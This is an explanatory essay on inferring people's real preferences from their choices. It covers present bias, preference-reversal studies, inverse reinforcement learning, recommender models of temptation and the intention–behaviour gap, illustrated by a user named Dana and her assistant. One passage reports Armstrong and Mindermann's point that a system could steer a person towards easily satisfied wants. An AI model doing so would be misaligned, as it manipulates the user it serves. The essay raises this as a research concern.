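To observe reversals, researchers need to have the same person choose from the same options twice, once in advance and once on the spot. Read and van Leeuwen did this in *Predicting Hunger* (1998) with 200 employees of banks, shops, a hospital and other workplaces in Amsterdam. They asked each person to choose a free snack, to be delivered at a stated time a week later, from apples, bananas, crisps, a nut snack, Mars bars and Snickers. When they returned, they told people that they could have any of the snacks, and denied having kept a note of the earlier choices.

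Of the 99 people who had chosen fruit in advance, roughly 70 took an unhealthy snack when it was in front of them, while only about five of the other 101 switched to fruit. If people had just been fickle, switches should have been about as common in each direction.

Hunger could also explain why people abandoned fruit, so Read and van Leeuwen varied the time of day. They assumed that people were hungry in the late afternoon and satisfied just after lunch, and scheduled some people to choose in the same state both times. Of the people who had picked fruit, 62% of those satisfied at both visits abandoned it, as did 82% of those hungry at both. The second figure is based on only 11 people. A change of appetite can't easily explain these switches. Read and van Leeuwen compare these people to smokers who promise to quit after a last cigarette. They know how strong the desire is because they are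 feeling it, but they demand self-control only from their future selves.

But hunger distorted the advance choices. Among people choosing a snack to eat later, at a time when they would be full, 44% of those who were hungry when they chose picked an unhealthy one, compared with 26% of those who had just eaten. So it matters whether Dana writes her Sunday plan before or after lunch.

Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, used data much closer to a behavioural record. Quickflix, an Australian company, gave them four months of data on 4,474 customers, who rented 101,545 DVDs by post. Each customer kept an ordered list of films to receive and paid a flat monthly fee to hold three at a time, with no late fees. The researchers scored every film on a scale from "want" (mostly short-term pleasure) to "should" (mostly long-term benefit), extrapolating from volunteers'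 ratings of 500 titles. They predicted that customers would list "should" films early but watch them late.

Customers kept "should" films longer than "want" films, but the effect was small. The same customer would keep a wartime documentary about the Kokoda campaign roughly a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*. When a customer received two films in succession, they returned them in reverse order 13.3% of the time if the earlier film was more of a "should", compared with 11.3% if it was more of a "want".

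Given those percentages, an assistant that treated every such reversal as a lapse would probably be wrong about many of them. There were about 800 reversals in which the worthier film had come first, and roughly 680 of them would have occurred at the lower rate anyway. Milkman and colleagues also estimated the effect on holding time separately for 3,915 customers. These customers averaged about 26 rentals each, similar to the 26 Fridays in Dana's record, and the effect was in the predicted direction for only 55% of them.

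Customers might also have had a sensible reason to keep a documentary, such as waiting for the right mood. Milkman and colleagues argue against this explanation because people held worthy films for less extra time as they gained experience, which suggests they were correcting a mistake. Their argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because people could also have learned from experience how often the mood arrives. In a separate survey, they asked 121 people who had returned such a pair in reverse order why they did so. Just under 65% said the "want" film was more appealing when the moment came, and 31% said they were saving the other film for when they were in the mood.

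Sadoff and colleagues tested for reversals in grocery choices in low-income neighbourhoods of Chicago and Los Angeles. They signed up 389 shoppers for free home deliveries without telling them it was an experiment. Each shopper filled a $10 basket from 20 foods, half fruit and vegetables and half sweets and salty snacks. When the basket arrived a week later, the delivery person unexpectedly offered to exchange up to four items. All the foods on offer had been available a week before.

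Across all the deliveries with a surprise exchange, 46% of shoppers swapped something at least once. Of the 203 baskets that changed, 112 had a different balance of snacks to fruit and vegetables, and 96 of those moved towards snacks. The other 91 kept the same balance, as when someone swaps one snack for another. So more than half of the changed baskets showed no shift towards snacks. Swapping once was also a weak predictor of what a shopper would do next. In Los Angeles, 28 of 34 shoppers who had swapped at one delivery swapped at the next, but so did 29 of 51 who had left their first basket alone.

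The snack study produced by far the largest reversals, probably because people could eat the snack on the spot. Shoppers in Los Angeles reported eating most of their groceries within three days, which is soon but not immediate. A takeaway that arrives in half an hour is closer to the snack in how soon it can be eaten.

### How strong is present bias?

Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, combined 86 studies and estimated an average β of 0.938 for money (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) and 0.750 for other rewards (0.643 to 0.857). The bias for real effort falls between the bias for money and the bias for things people consume. It makes sense that the bias for money is small, because someone who receives $20 today need not spend it today.

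Dana would cook on Friday under the estimate for money (6 × 0.938 − 5 = 0.63). She would order under the estimate for other rewards (6 × 0.750 − 5 = −0.5), though her threshold of 0.83 lies inside that estimate's confidence interval. Her 5 and 6 are invented, so the example isn't evidence about real cooks, but it does show that an assistant could get the wrong answer by applying a β measured with money to dinner.

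These averages may also need revising. *Present Bias in Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, a thesis from Charles University in Prague, covers 1,050 estimates from 130 studies. The estimates vary greatly around an unweighted mean of 0.919. The thesis reports signs of selective publication mainly in field studies and studies of real effort, the two kinds most relevant to Dana. Cheung and colleagues found no such signs for non-monetary rewards. Because these findings conflict, the 0.750 is less certain than its interval suggests.

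β may vary even within one person. In *Temptation*, Reddinger (2025) asked workers to divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, and compared choices made two days ahead with choices made just before the work began. Present bias was far greater when the consequence was certain as well as immediate. Ordering a takeaway is a nearly certain way to avoid cooking, so Dana may be more present-biased when deciding on the sofa than a general questionnaire would suggest.

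### Other causes of a reversal

Present bias is only one reason a person's choice may differ from their plan. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias (2026)* shows that a model in which people's discounting varies at random can also produce reversals. More ordinary causes include new information, mood, lack of money and jobs that turn out harder than expected. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, list hunger, arousal and scarcity as things that change what people want, apart from the passage of time.

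If Dana changes her plans because of new information, the changes should usually go in both directions. She would sometimes plan a takeaway and then cook, perhaps because a friend has brought round some fish. If she abandons cooking on 18 Fridays and never abandons a planned takeaway, chance surprises are a poor explanation. The snack and grocery studies rely on the same reasoning. It fails when surprises mostly push people one way, as they do at work, where a five o'clock meeting is much more likely to overrun than to finish early.

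Spoiled food is one such surprise. In Chicago, Sadoff and colleagues offered only perishable fruit and vegetables and only non-perishable snacks, so shoppers might have been rejecting bruised produce. For Los Angeles they chose mostly perishable snacks, such as sweet bread from the bakery, and shoppers again shifted away from fruit and vegetables.

Lack of money can't explain much in any of the three studies, because participants could change their minds for free. An assistant can rarely rule it out that way. If a user plans to buy an annual rail pass and then buys a weekly one, the assistant should check whether such reversals cluster in the days before payday. For Dana, a takeaway costs more than the leeks, so being short of money should make her more likely to cook.

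Unforeseen effort is the hardest rival explanation to exclude because it shifts behaviour in the same direction as present bias. Suppose Dana has no present bias, but she expects the effort of cooking to be 5 and discovers on Friday that it is 6.8. Cooking is then worth 6 − 6.8 = −0.8, the same as for the Dana with a β of 0.7, so she too will plan to cook and then order.

Dana's choice at seven this Friday about whether to cook *next* Friday can help separate the two explanations. She now knows how tired she is and how much work the recipe takes. If she has only misjudged the effort, she should choose takeaway for next week too, but if she is present-biased, she should choose to cook, because next week's effort is still in the future. Read and van Leeuwen made a similar comparison with people who were hungry both times. The test is imperfect because she may believe that next Friday will be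 easier. The record might already contain a choice like this about the following week. For example, Dana might add leeks to next Friday's grocery delivery at 7:10, six minutes after ordering the curry.

### The times a record would need

Many purchase histories record only the time of the order, which is not enough for these comparisons. To detect a reversal, the assistant also needs to know when Dana made the plan, which day it was for, and when the food arrived. If she orders at noon on Friday for delivery at seven, she is still choosing in advance, and being on the sofa in the evening has little influence on what she orders.

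Quickflix recorded the dates on which it posted each film and received it back, but not when the film reached the customer or when anyone watched it. Because the delivery dates were missing, Milkman and colleagues assumed that each disc spent one day in the post. Their estimate of the effect on reversals was larger when they assumed a longer time.

The app also needs to keep a history of changes to each plan. If Dana replaces "cook" with "takeaway" on Friday evening and the app keeps only the latest version, the plan matches her order and the record doesn't show that she changed it. If the app copies last week's plan automatically, the record shows a new decision every Sunday that she may never have made. The assistant also needs to know which options were available each time, since she can't have turned down a recipe whose ingredients were out of stock.

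Finally, the assistant needs to know when information reached Dana. A calendar usually stores when someone created each entry. If a colleague added Friday's five o'clock meeting on Thursday afternoon, she could not have allowed for it in her Sunday plan. If it had been in her calendar for a month, the meeting is a much weaker explanation for the curry.

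## What can be inferred from choices alone

Even if Dana's record had every necessary timestamp, an assistant would still have to infer what she wants from what she did. The standard method is inverse planning, which machine-learning researchers also call inverse reinforcement learning. It starts with a model of how a person with given preferences would choose, then infers the preferences that best explain her choices. The inferred preferences depend heavily on the model, and the assistant can't tell from the choices alone which model is right.

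### From Dana's dinners to her preferences

The model has to allow for some inconsistency, since Dana cooks on some Fridays and not on others. Researchers often use the softmax rule, which makes the probability of each option proportional to

e^(α × value)

where α (alpha) sets how reliably she picks the better option. If α is 0, she picks at random. If it is very large, she almost always picks whatever is worth most to her at that moment.

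In the earlier example, present bias made cooking worth −0.8 to Dana on Friday evening, while ordering was worth zero. If α is 1, she cooks with probability e^−0.8 ÷ (e^−0.8 + 1), or 31%. That happens to match her record of eight home-cooked dinners in 26 weeks. But anything else that makes cooking worth −0.8 on Friday fits those dinners equally well:

| Explanation | Chance that she plans to cook on Sunday | Chance that she cooks on Friday |
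|---|---|---|
| She is present-biased (β = 0.7). | 67% | 31% |
| She has no bias, and cooking isn't worth the effort to her. | 31% | 31% |
| She has no bias, but cooking is always more effort than she expected. | 73% | 31% |

Inverse planning multiplies the probability of Dana's choices under each explanation by how plausible that explanation was beforehand. Her Sunday plans can distinguish between the three explanations, though her Friday dinners can't. If she made a fresh plan on each of 26 Sundays and always chose cooking, the plans favour present bias over a simple dislike of cooking by more than 400 million to one. If the app copied her first plan 25 times, she made only one decision, and the odds are about two to one.

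Unexpected effort fits the 26 plans even better than present bias, by roughly ten to one. An assistant whose model left out this possibility would be almost certain, perhaps wrongly, that Dana was present-biased.

### Two doughnuts and a café

Evans and colleagues wrote a program that infers a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together. Its agents walk around a small map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. The agents choose by the softmax rule. They discount hyperbolically, as described earlier, dividing the value of anything *d* steps away by 1 + *kd*. Each restaurant gives one benefit on arrival and another a step later, so the model can represent food that is tempting now and disappointing afterwards.

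An example with invented numbers shows how this produces a lapse. Suppose *k* is 1, a doughnut shop is three steps away, and the café is two steps beyond it. The doughnut gives 6 on arrival and nothing later, while the café gives 3 on arrival and 9 a step later. At the start, the doughnut is worth 6/4 = 1.5 and the café 3/6 + 9/7 = 1.8, so the agent heads for the café. At the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 6 and the café 3/3 + 9/4 = 3.25, so she goes in.

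A naive agent doesn't foresee this temptation, while a sophisticated one may take a longer route to avoid the doughnuts. When an agent walks towards the café but stops for a doughnut, the program infers that she either chooses very erratically or is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnut, or she would not have set out for it, but not by enough to walk past the shop.

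In one case, the program was given three trips by the same agent. She went to the doughnut shop twice and the café once, taking the long way round on the café trip. The program gave a probability of 0.59 (plus or minus 0.05) that she preferred the café. A version that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts and had to treat the café trip as noise. The 0.59 depends partly on the program's prior assumptions, and it rises if they make very erratic agents less probable.

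Evans and colleagues then asked people to explain the same routes. One group of 120 people first saw two trips suggesting that the agent liked the café. They rated highest the explanations in which she gave in to temptation or avoided it. People who saw no earlier trips more often suggested that the agent didn't know about a nearer doughnut shop, or liked the farther one better. The program also ranked false beliefs and preferences above temptation.

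For the three trips, 54% of 50 people thought the agent preferred the café. That is close to the program's 59%, but the margin of error was 7 points, so the judges may have been evenly split. The agent was only a line on a map, so the judges could not be right or wrong about what it preferred. Agreement with human judges shows that the program reasons somewhat as people do, and Evans and colleagues said that finding a better standard was a priority for later work.

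### Explanations that fit perfectly

The program could reach 0.59 only because its designers had limited the ways an agent could go wrong. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what happens without such limits. They split a person into a reward function, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all her biases. They also assumed that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, so more data could not help.

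Any reward function then fits, because some planner will turn it into the behaviour observed. The table applies their main examples to Dana.

| What Dana wants | How she plans | What an assistant would do for her |
|---|---|---|
| The savings and leftovers, which outweigh the effort of cooking | With present bias | Arrange for her to cook every Friday |
| Whatever she did each time | Perfectly | Copy the record |
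| Nothing | By a fixed routine that ignores her wants | Anything |
| The opposite of whatever she did | Perfectly backwards | Order on the nights she cooked, and the reverse |
| To have the effort and avoid the savings and leftovers | Backwards, with present bias | Order takeaway every Friday |

Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists do, would not help the assistant rule out the three middle rows, because they are among the simplest explanations possible. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward function. Running the planner on the reward function reproduces Dana's behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than a description of her behaviour. The three middle rows need little more than that description. For example, a programmer can get "she wants whatever she did" by taking the description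 and adding an instruction to award one point for each matching action.

The last row is the same as the first except for two minus signs, one on what Dana wants and one on how she plans. The signs cancel, so her behaviour stays the same, and the program is only a few characters longer. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish what she wants from its exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved these results for any programming language in which such small changes take little code. They also argued, without proving it, that the sensible explanation is much *more* complex than the silly ones. It has to specify each bias in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also has to settle questions that people disagree about, and that one person may answer differently when they are reworded. This argument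 seems plausible, but simplicity fails to single out the sensible explanation even without it, because adding the minus signs takes so little code. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem.

The assistant needs assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. Assuming that people don't systematically pursue the opposite of what they want removes the last two rows. Assuming that Dana wants some things more than others, and can fail to get them, removes the next two. Choosing between the sensible explanations that remain, such as present bias and a plan she never meant, takes further assumptions. People make assumptions like these about each other all the time and often agree, which is presumably why the backwards Dana sounds absurd. But they didn't get these assumptions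 from watching behaviour alone. The proof doesn't depend on any particular algorithm, so a more capable AI model can't avoid the problem by predicting better.

Knowing the reasoning behind a choice could help show what a person wants. In an example from the same paper, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. Her call alone doesn't show whether she wants his money or wants to flatter him by losing. She wants the money if she called because her cards gave her a good chance of winning, and she wants to flatter him if she called because his confidence made her think she would probably lose. An assistant rarely has access to reasoning like this, though a user who thinks aloud in messages provides some of it.

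Outside influence creates a similar ambiguity. If a half-price offer reaches Dana at 6:55 and she orders at 7:04, her behaviour doesn't show whether she wants takeaway when it is cheap or the offer pushed her into something she doesn't want. Armstrong and Mindermann add that a system trying to satisfy a person's inferred wants could gain by steering that person towards wants that are easy to satisfy. Dana's assistant, for example, could satisfy her more easily if she loved the Friday curry than if she were trying to cook.

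### When the assistant knows the bias

Knowing exactly how Dana discounts the future would remove much of this freedom, but perhaps not enough. Skalse and Abate studied an observer who knows a person's discounting and whether she is naive or sophisticated, and who has unlimited data on how often she takes each action.

In the earlier gym example, the same rewards lead to three patterns of behaviour. A naive person joins but goes home without exercising, a sophisticated person never joins, and a "resolute" person joins and exercises because she keeps to her original plan.

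Different rewards can also produce the same behaviour. In the next table, Ann has the rewards from the paper. Bea is an invented second member who likes carrying a gym card and gets nothing from exercise. Both are naive and divide a reward *t* steps away by 1 + *t*.

| | Ann | Bea |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for joining | −1 | 1 |
| Reward for exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Later benefit | 30 | 0 |
| Value of joining, at the start | −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 | 1, as she doesn't plan to exercise |
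| Value of exercising, once she has joined | −16 + 30/2 = −1 | −1 |
| Value of exercising, with no discounting | −16 + 30 = 14 | −1 |

Under the softmax rule with α at 1, each woman joins with probability 73% and then exercises with probability 27%, so no amount of attendance data would tell them apart. Yet an assistant that got Ann to exercise would benefit her greatly by her own undiscounted values. The same push would only annoy Bea, whose case is like that of a Dana who never meant to cook.

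Skalse and Abate proved that this problem is general. In almost any environment with a definite end, for every reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour but makes different actions optimal under another form of discounting. This holds unless both forms discount value equally over the first step. If a person discounts exponentially and the assistant uses the same discount rate on her behalf, the remaining ambiguity is harmless, because the same actions are optimal under all the candidate reward functions. The ambiguity does harm when the assistant tries to correct for her impatience, which is the relevant case for lapses.

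The theorem guarantees that a twin exists, but she may be unlikely. Most people who join gyms probably resemble Ann more than Bea, and an assistant may reasonably start from that assumption. It could also learn from a different choice, such as whether to accept a contract that obliged members to exercise. Ann wouldn't mind the contract, since she expects to exercise anyway, but Bea would object to it.

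Bias can also make a person's preferences easier to infer. Suppose Dana has no present bias, plans to cook, and then cooks. Her assistant learns only that the later benefit of cooking exceeds the effort, which is 5. Now suppose that she plans to cook but orders food instead, and that the assistant knows her β is 0.7. Her plan still shows that the benefit is above 5, but her order adds an upper limit of 5 ÷ 0.7, or about 7.1.

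Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found the same effect in simulations. They gave simulated people eight kinds of bias, including short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control, and measured how well an observer who knew the bias could infer their rewards. With enough data, the observer could learn more from seven of the eight biases, at least at some strength, than from perfect rationality. In a driving task, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their preferences, so the observer learned almost nothing from watching them. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and the observer learned about half of what there was to know about their preferences.

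The benefit depends on having roughly the right model. When the observer treated a systematically biased human as rational but noisy, its estimates could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. Knowing the type of bias but not its strength was often good enough. Likewise, an assistant that wrongly put Dana's β at 0.9 would place the benefit of cooking between 5 and 5.6, below the true figure of 6, but would still conclude that cooking is worth the effort. An assistant that thought her merely erratic would infer from her 18 orders that it isn't.

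These results are more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's, partly because the observer had less to rule out. In the simpler simulations, it chose among 64 or 25 possible reward functions, whereas Skalse and Abate allowed every possible one, including Bea's. Chan and colleagues used simulated humans because nobody can look up a real person's reward function to check the answer. For the same reason, their simulations can't show how well the method would work on Dana.

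### Adding a second kind of evidence

Another approach is to collect a second kind of data that lapses and endorsed choices affect differently. Kleinberg and colleagues, who imagined the guest with the bowl of crisps, show why a video platform would need this. In their model, a viewer has an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2", whose preferences they treat as the viewer's own. Four numbers describe a session:

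- *v* is the average value of a video to system 2;
- *W* is the value of the time it takes, if spent elsewhere;
- *q* is the chance, after each video, that system 2 wants more;
- *p* is the chance that a video hooks system 1, so that the viewer goes on to the next one regardless. They call this "moreishness".

If the viewer uses the platform, the expected number of videos watched is 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*). The first term is the number system 2 wanted, and the second is the number the viewer watches after system 2 wants to stop. The expected benefit to system 2 is (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

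Two viewers both have a *v* of 3 and a *W* of 1. The first has a *q* of 0.75 and a *p* of 0.5, and the second has a *q* of 0.5 and a *p* of 0.75. Each watches five videos on average. Swapping *p* and *q* does not affect session length, so even a full record of how long their sessions last would not distinguish them. But the first viewer wanted four of the five videos and gains 7 from a session, while the second wanted two and gains 1.

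If the platform makes its videos even more moreish, the second viewer's sessions lengthen until *p* reaches 0.8, when the viewer watches six videos on average and gains nothing. Up to that point, the platform's statistics show only growing success. Any further increase in *p* makes the viewer quit altogether.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways to tell such viewers apart. The platform could ask a few people how satisfied they were with each session. The first viewer's satisfaction rises with session length, while the second's eventually falls. The platform could also ask how much people had meant to watch, check whether long sessions go with fewer visits, or insert a suggested break and see who leaves. Surveys produce far less data than viewing does, but the platform can use a few answers to learn which kinds of video are moreish and interpret the rest of its data accordingly.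 Dana's assistant could likewise ask about three or four Fridays instead of all 26.

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, looked for the second kind of evidence in behaviour itself, namely in when people come back. In their model, every session makes another visit more likely for a while. A session *s* days ago adds this much to today's rate of visits:

*m* × *a*e^(−*as*) + *u* × *b*e^(−*bs*)

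Here *m* is the session's moreishness and *u* its usefulness to the user, while *a* and *b* set how fast each effect fades. The model assumes that *a* is larger than *b*, so the pull of moreish content fades faster. Most of the simulations used *a* = 4 and *b* = 1. With these values, after one day the effect of moreishness has fallen to about 2% of its initial strength and the effect of usefulness to about 37%.

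Agarwal and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the timing of visits is enough to recover both effects. One condition is that what users see doesn't depend on when they visited before, which many personalised feeds would violate. The method also needs a lot of data. In one test with about a million simulated sessions from a single user, the estimates were still poor when the two effects faded at the same speed.

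The larger difficulty is that visit times show at most that one effect fades quickly and another slowly. Treating the slow one as what is good for the user is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described. It is reasonable for clickbait, which people tire of, but it fails for a smoker who has returned to the same shop every morning for thirty years. Agarwal and colleagues say that they don't model long-term addiction. Under the same assumption, the persistence of Dana's Friday takeaway would count as evidence that it is good for her, even if it is a habit she dislikes.

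Two later recommender papers cite this work: *CTRL-Rec* (2025), on controlling recommendations in natural language, and *Recommender System as Slow and Fast Thinkers* (2026).

### Do ratings show what people value?

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, combine choices with ratings. They give every item two scores for each user, "enrichment" for its inherent value and "temptation" for its immediate appeal. In their model, a user chooses the item with the highest weighted average of the two scores. Users also rate items by a weighted average of these scores, and the key assumption is that enrichment has more weight in ratings than in choices.

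Suppose enrichment has a weight of 0.25 in a user's choices and 0.75 in their ratings, the typical values in the paper's simulations. A documentary scores 8 for enrichment and 2 for temptation, and a cat video scores 3 for enrichment and 9 for temptation.

| | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 2 = 3.5 | 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 2 = 6.5 |
| Cat video | 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 9 = 7.5 | 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 9 = 4.5 |

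The user watches the cat video but gives the documentary a higher rating. A platform that knew the weights and had estimated both scores could solve for enrichment and temptation, since it would have two equations and two unknowns.

The result depends on the assumption that enrichment counts for more in ratings than in choices. If it counted equally in both, the ratings would add nothing. If the weights were swapped, the same four scores would also fit exactly, but the cat video would have an enrichment of 9 and a temptation of 3, and the documentary would be the guilty pleasure.

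Anwar and colleagues justify their assumption by saying that people usually reflect more when they rate something than when they choose it. This is plausible for a film that someone rates the next day, but less plausible for a thumbs-up that a viewer taps while still laughing. A rating that friends can see may also reflect how the viewer wants to look. Asking people to rate something is also different from asking what they would ideally like to prefer.

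Their experiments don't test the assumption. They tried the method on real data from MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings. MovieLens doesn't record which films people turned down, so they simulated those choices, and they assumed that the ratings measured enrichment alone. They treated the resulting estimates as the truth about simulated users. Their method gave these users more enrichment than recommenders based only on ratings or only on clicks, which shows that it works if the assumption is true. To find out whether the assumption is true, researchers would need to compare ratings and choices with a third measure, such as what people say about the same films a month later, and justify trusting that measure.

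A more robust lesson from the paper is that recommending the worthiest option can backfire. One of its authors ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and eventually saw it on a 15-hour flight. The best recommendation depends on how likely the person is to take it up and what they would do otherwise. A lasagne might be worth 8 to Dana, but she would make it only one time in ten and otherwise order a curry worth 2, so suggesting it yields 2.6 on average. Suggesting quick noodles worth 6, which she would cook six times in ten and otherwise order the same curry, yields 4.4.

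Ratings are a worse guide to Dana's Friday takeaway orders than to her film choices. When the delivery app asks her at eight o'clock to rate the curry, she may well give it five stars because it was hot, quick and delicious. Her rating shows that she thought the curry was good, but not whether she is glad she ordered it instead of cooking.

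## Stated resolutions as evidence

If Dana had announced her plan in advance, the assistant could compare the curry with what she had set out to do. Suppose she says on Sunday, "I'm cooking on Friday, even if I'm tired", and at 7:04 on Friday she orders. The assistant might reason as follows:

1. Dana resolved to cook on Friday.
2. Resolutions express a person's considered judgment.
3. She ordered because she was tired, and tiredness is the inclination she made the resolution to withstand.
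4. Therefore, the order was a lapse.

Ostapiuk (2022) gives economists similar advice in *Weakness of will. The limitations of revealed preference theory*. Ostapiuk argues that intentions indicate what people really want, while choices often result from passing desires, and that following intentions supports a person's autonomy. But an assistant that always followed stated intentions would trust whatever Dana said on Sunday as uncritically as one that copied her orders would trust what she did on Friday.

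The conclusion also doesn't quite follow from the premises. Holton's water-drinker gave in to the inclination he had meant to resist, but he was right to, because his resolution was foolish from the start. The argument therefore needs the further premise that Dana had no good reason to give up.

### Goals, wishes and predictions

The first premise is easy to get wrong because people use the same words for different states of mind. In *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, Sheeran and Webb (2016) distinguish goal intentions, which aim at an outcome, from behavioural intentions, which are instructions to oneself to do a particular thing. A resolution is a behavioural intention that the person means to protect against a later inclination. A wish involves no commitment, and a prediction is a belief about what she will do.

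| What Dana says on Sunday | What it is | What follows if she orders a curry on Friday |
|---|---|---|
| "I want to eat better this year." | A goal | Very little, since one curry is compatible with it |
| "It would be lovely to cook on Fridays." | A wish | Nothing, since she never settled on cooking |
| "I'll probably cook on Friday." | A prediction | Her forecast was wrong |
| "I'm cooking on Friday, even if I'm tired." | A resolution | She may have lapsed |

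"I'll cook on Friday" could belong in any of the last three rows. The assistant can often find out which by asking, "Even if you're tired?"

### Whose judgment a resolution expresses

The second premise fails if Dana made the resolution to please her partner or dietician. Even with nobody to please, it fails if she absorbed the idea that good parents cook on Fridays and repeats it sincerely without ever asking herself whether she agrees. Sheeran and Webb report that intentions based on a person's own beliefs about what the action will lead to predict behaviour better than intentions based on social pressure. That fits the idea that borrowed resolutions express less of the person's own judgment, but social pressure may also just motivate people less when nobody is watching.

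A resolution can also be wishful. Students underestimate how long their coursework will take, and people who are calm or full don't allow for how they will feel when aroused or hungry. If Dana thinks cooking dinner takes twenty minutes when it takes an hour, her judgment that cooking is better may depend on that mistake.

Some over-optimism is useful. Sheeran and Webb describe research by Zhang and Fishbach in which people put more effort into optimistic goals than realistic ones and performed better as a result. Dana might resolve to cook every Friday in the hope of managing it half the time. An assistant that counted every takeaway as a lapse would report repeated failures in a plan that was working.

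Vague resolutions have a different problem, because someone has to decide what counts as breaking them. If Dana resolves to "eat better" and an assistant decides for her whether a spinach curry breaks the resolution, the assistant is enforcing its own idea of eating better.

Resolutions also go out of date, sometimes within days. *Beyond the cross‐section* (Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies that repeatedly asked people about their intentions to be physically active. Changes within the same person made up about half of the variation in intentions in one study and 71% in the other. Dana may no longer hold Sunday's resolution by Friday. If she dropped it on Friday morning, before she was tired, she is more likely to have reconsidered properly than if she dropped it at seven in the evening.

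### Why she gave up

The third premise is about what caused the order, and people fail to carry out their intentions for many reasons besides temptation, including forgetting. In an experiment that Sheeran and Webb describe, 8% of young, healthy participants forgot an intended action after a delay of only five seconds, and 24% forgot when they had to divide their attention. Or Dana might remember the plan but find that she never bought the noodles.

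She may also be ordering out of habit. After so many takeaways on the same evening each week, walking through the door may be enough to make her open the app, even if she isn't tired. She would still be going against her resolution and might want help, but the help would have to interrupt the habit. Reminding her of the reasons for cooking would do little if she wasn't weighing reasons when she ordered.

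Asking Dana why she ordered may not settle the question either. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), users ranked urgency as the most important influence on whether they wanted an AI's help, but its correlation with their choices was about zero. Effort was the best predictor, with a correlation of about 0.6. The average ranks of urgency and effort were close (2.06 and 2.18), so their order means little, but two-thirds of 50 written reflections mentioned urgency, which suggests that users did overestimate its influence. If Dana says she ordered because she was in a rush, she may sincerely believe that and still be wrong.

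### How often people do what they intend

Psychologists call the difference between what people intend and what they do the intention–behaviour gap. In 2002 Paschal Sheeran combined the results of 422 studies and found a correlation of 0.53 between intentions and later behaviour, which means intentions accounted for about 28% of the variation in what people did. *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) gives a lower correlation of 0.42 across 465 studies, or about 18% of the variation. *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.41 for exercise alone.

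In the studies that controlled for past behaviour, the correlation was only 0.22. This is the most relevant figure for an assistant, which already has a record of the user's past behaviour. Conner and Norman still class it as a medium-to-large effect, but it means Dana's stated intention would improve a forecast only modestly.

People fail to act on an intention more often than they act without one. According to Prestwich (2015), Sheeran's review of studies on exercise, condom use and cancer screening found that a median of 47% of people who intended to act did not, while a median of 7% of people who did not intend to act did so anyway.

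These percentages show how much an observer can infer from behaviour about intentions. Imagine 200 people, half of whom intend to exercise:

- Of the 100 who intend to, 53 exercise and 47 don't.
- Of the 100 who don't intend to, seven exercise and 93 don't.

Of the 60 people who exercise, 53 (88%) meant to, but so did 47 (34%) of the 140 who don't. Doing something is therefore good evidence that a person meant to, but not doing it is much weaker evidence that they didn't.

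A broken plan doesn't show that the plan was insincere. Hare would have objected that people who don't carry out a plan can't really have meant it. But if stated intentions were only talk, changing them should make no difference to behaviour. Webb and Sheeran tested this in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006), which combines 47 experiments that strengthened people's intentions. Conner and Norman report that, on average, the treatments strengthened intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behaviour by 0.36. Some of the change in behaviour probably had other causes, because 15 further experiments barely affected intentions (0.07) and still changed behaviour by 0.20. Even so, the larger change in the first group suggests that intentions partly drive behaviour.

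The 47% includes people who forgot, fell ill or sensibly changed their minds, so it is not a lapse rate. Many of them had also never made anything as firm as a resolution. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* explains that the usual questionnaires ask how far people agree with statements such as "I intend to engage in physical activity at least five times per week", and someone can agree only slightly. Jekauc and colleagues add that a pattern across a group need not hold for any one member. Dana might carry out her Tuesday plans every week but hardly ever carry out her Friday plans.

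Resolutions are useful to an assistant partly because people don't always keep them. If people always kept them, resolutions would add nothing to the behavioural record.

### Gym members

Gym memberships are a good test of whether people sincerely intend to exercise, because people pay for them. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) uses about three years of data on 7,752 members of three New England health clubs, where staff swiped a card at every visit. Members who paid over $70 a month for unlimited use averaged 4.36 visits a month in their first six months, or about $17 per visit. A ten-visit pass cost $100, and 80% of these members would have saved money by paying per visit.

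Gym members seem to expect to go more often than they do. DellaVigna and Malmendier surveyed 48 people in a shopping mall, and those who used a health club predicted an average of 9.5 visits in the following month. Members of the three clubs they studied averaged 4.17 visits a month. The comparison is indirect because these were different people. A later experiment followed 836 new members of one gym. According to Quartz's *the surefire way to motivate yourself to go to the gym*, they predicted three visits a week, but went twice in the first week and only once a week after eight weeks.

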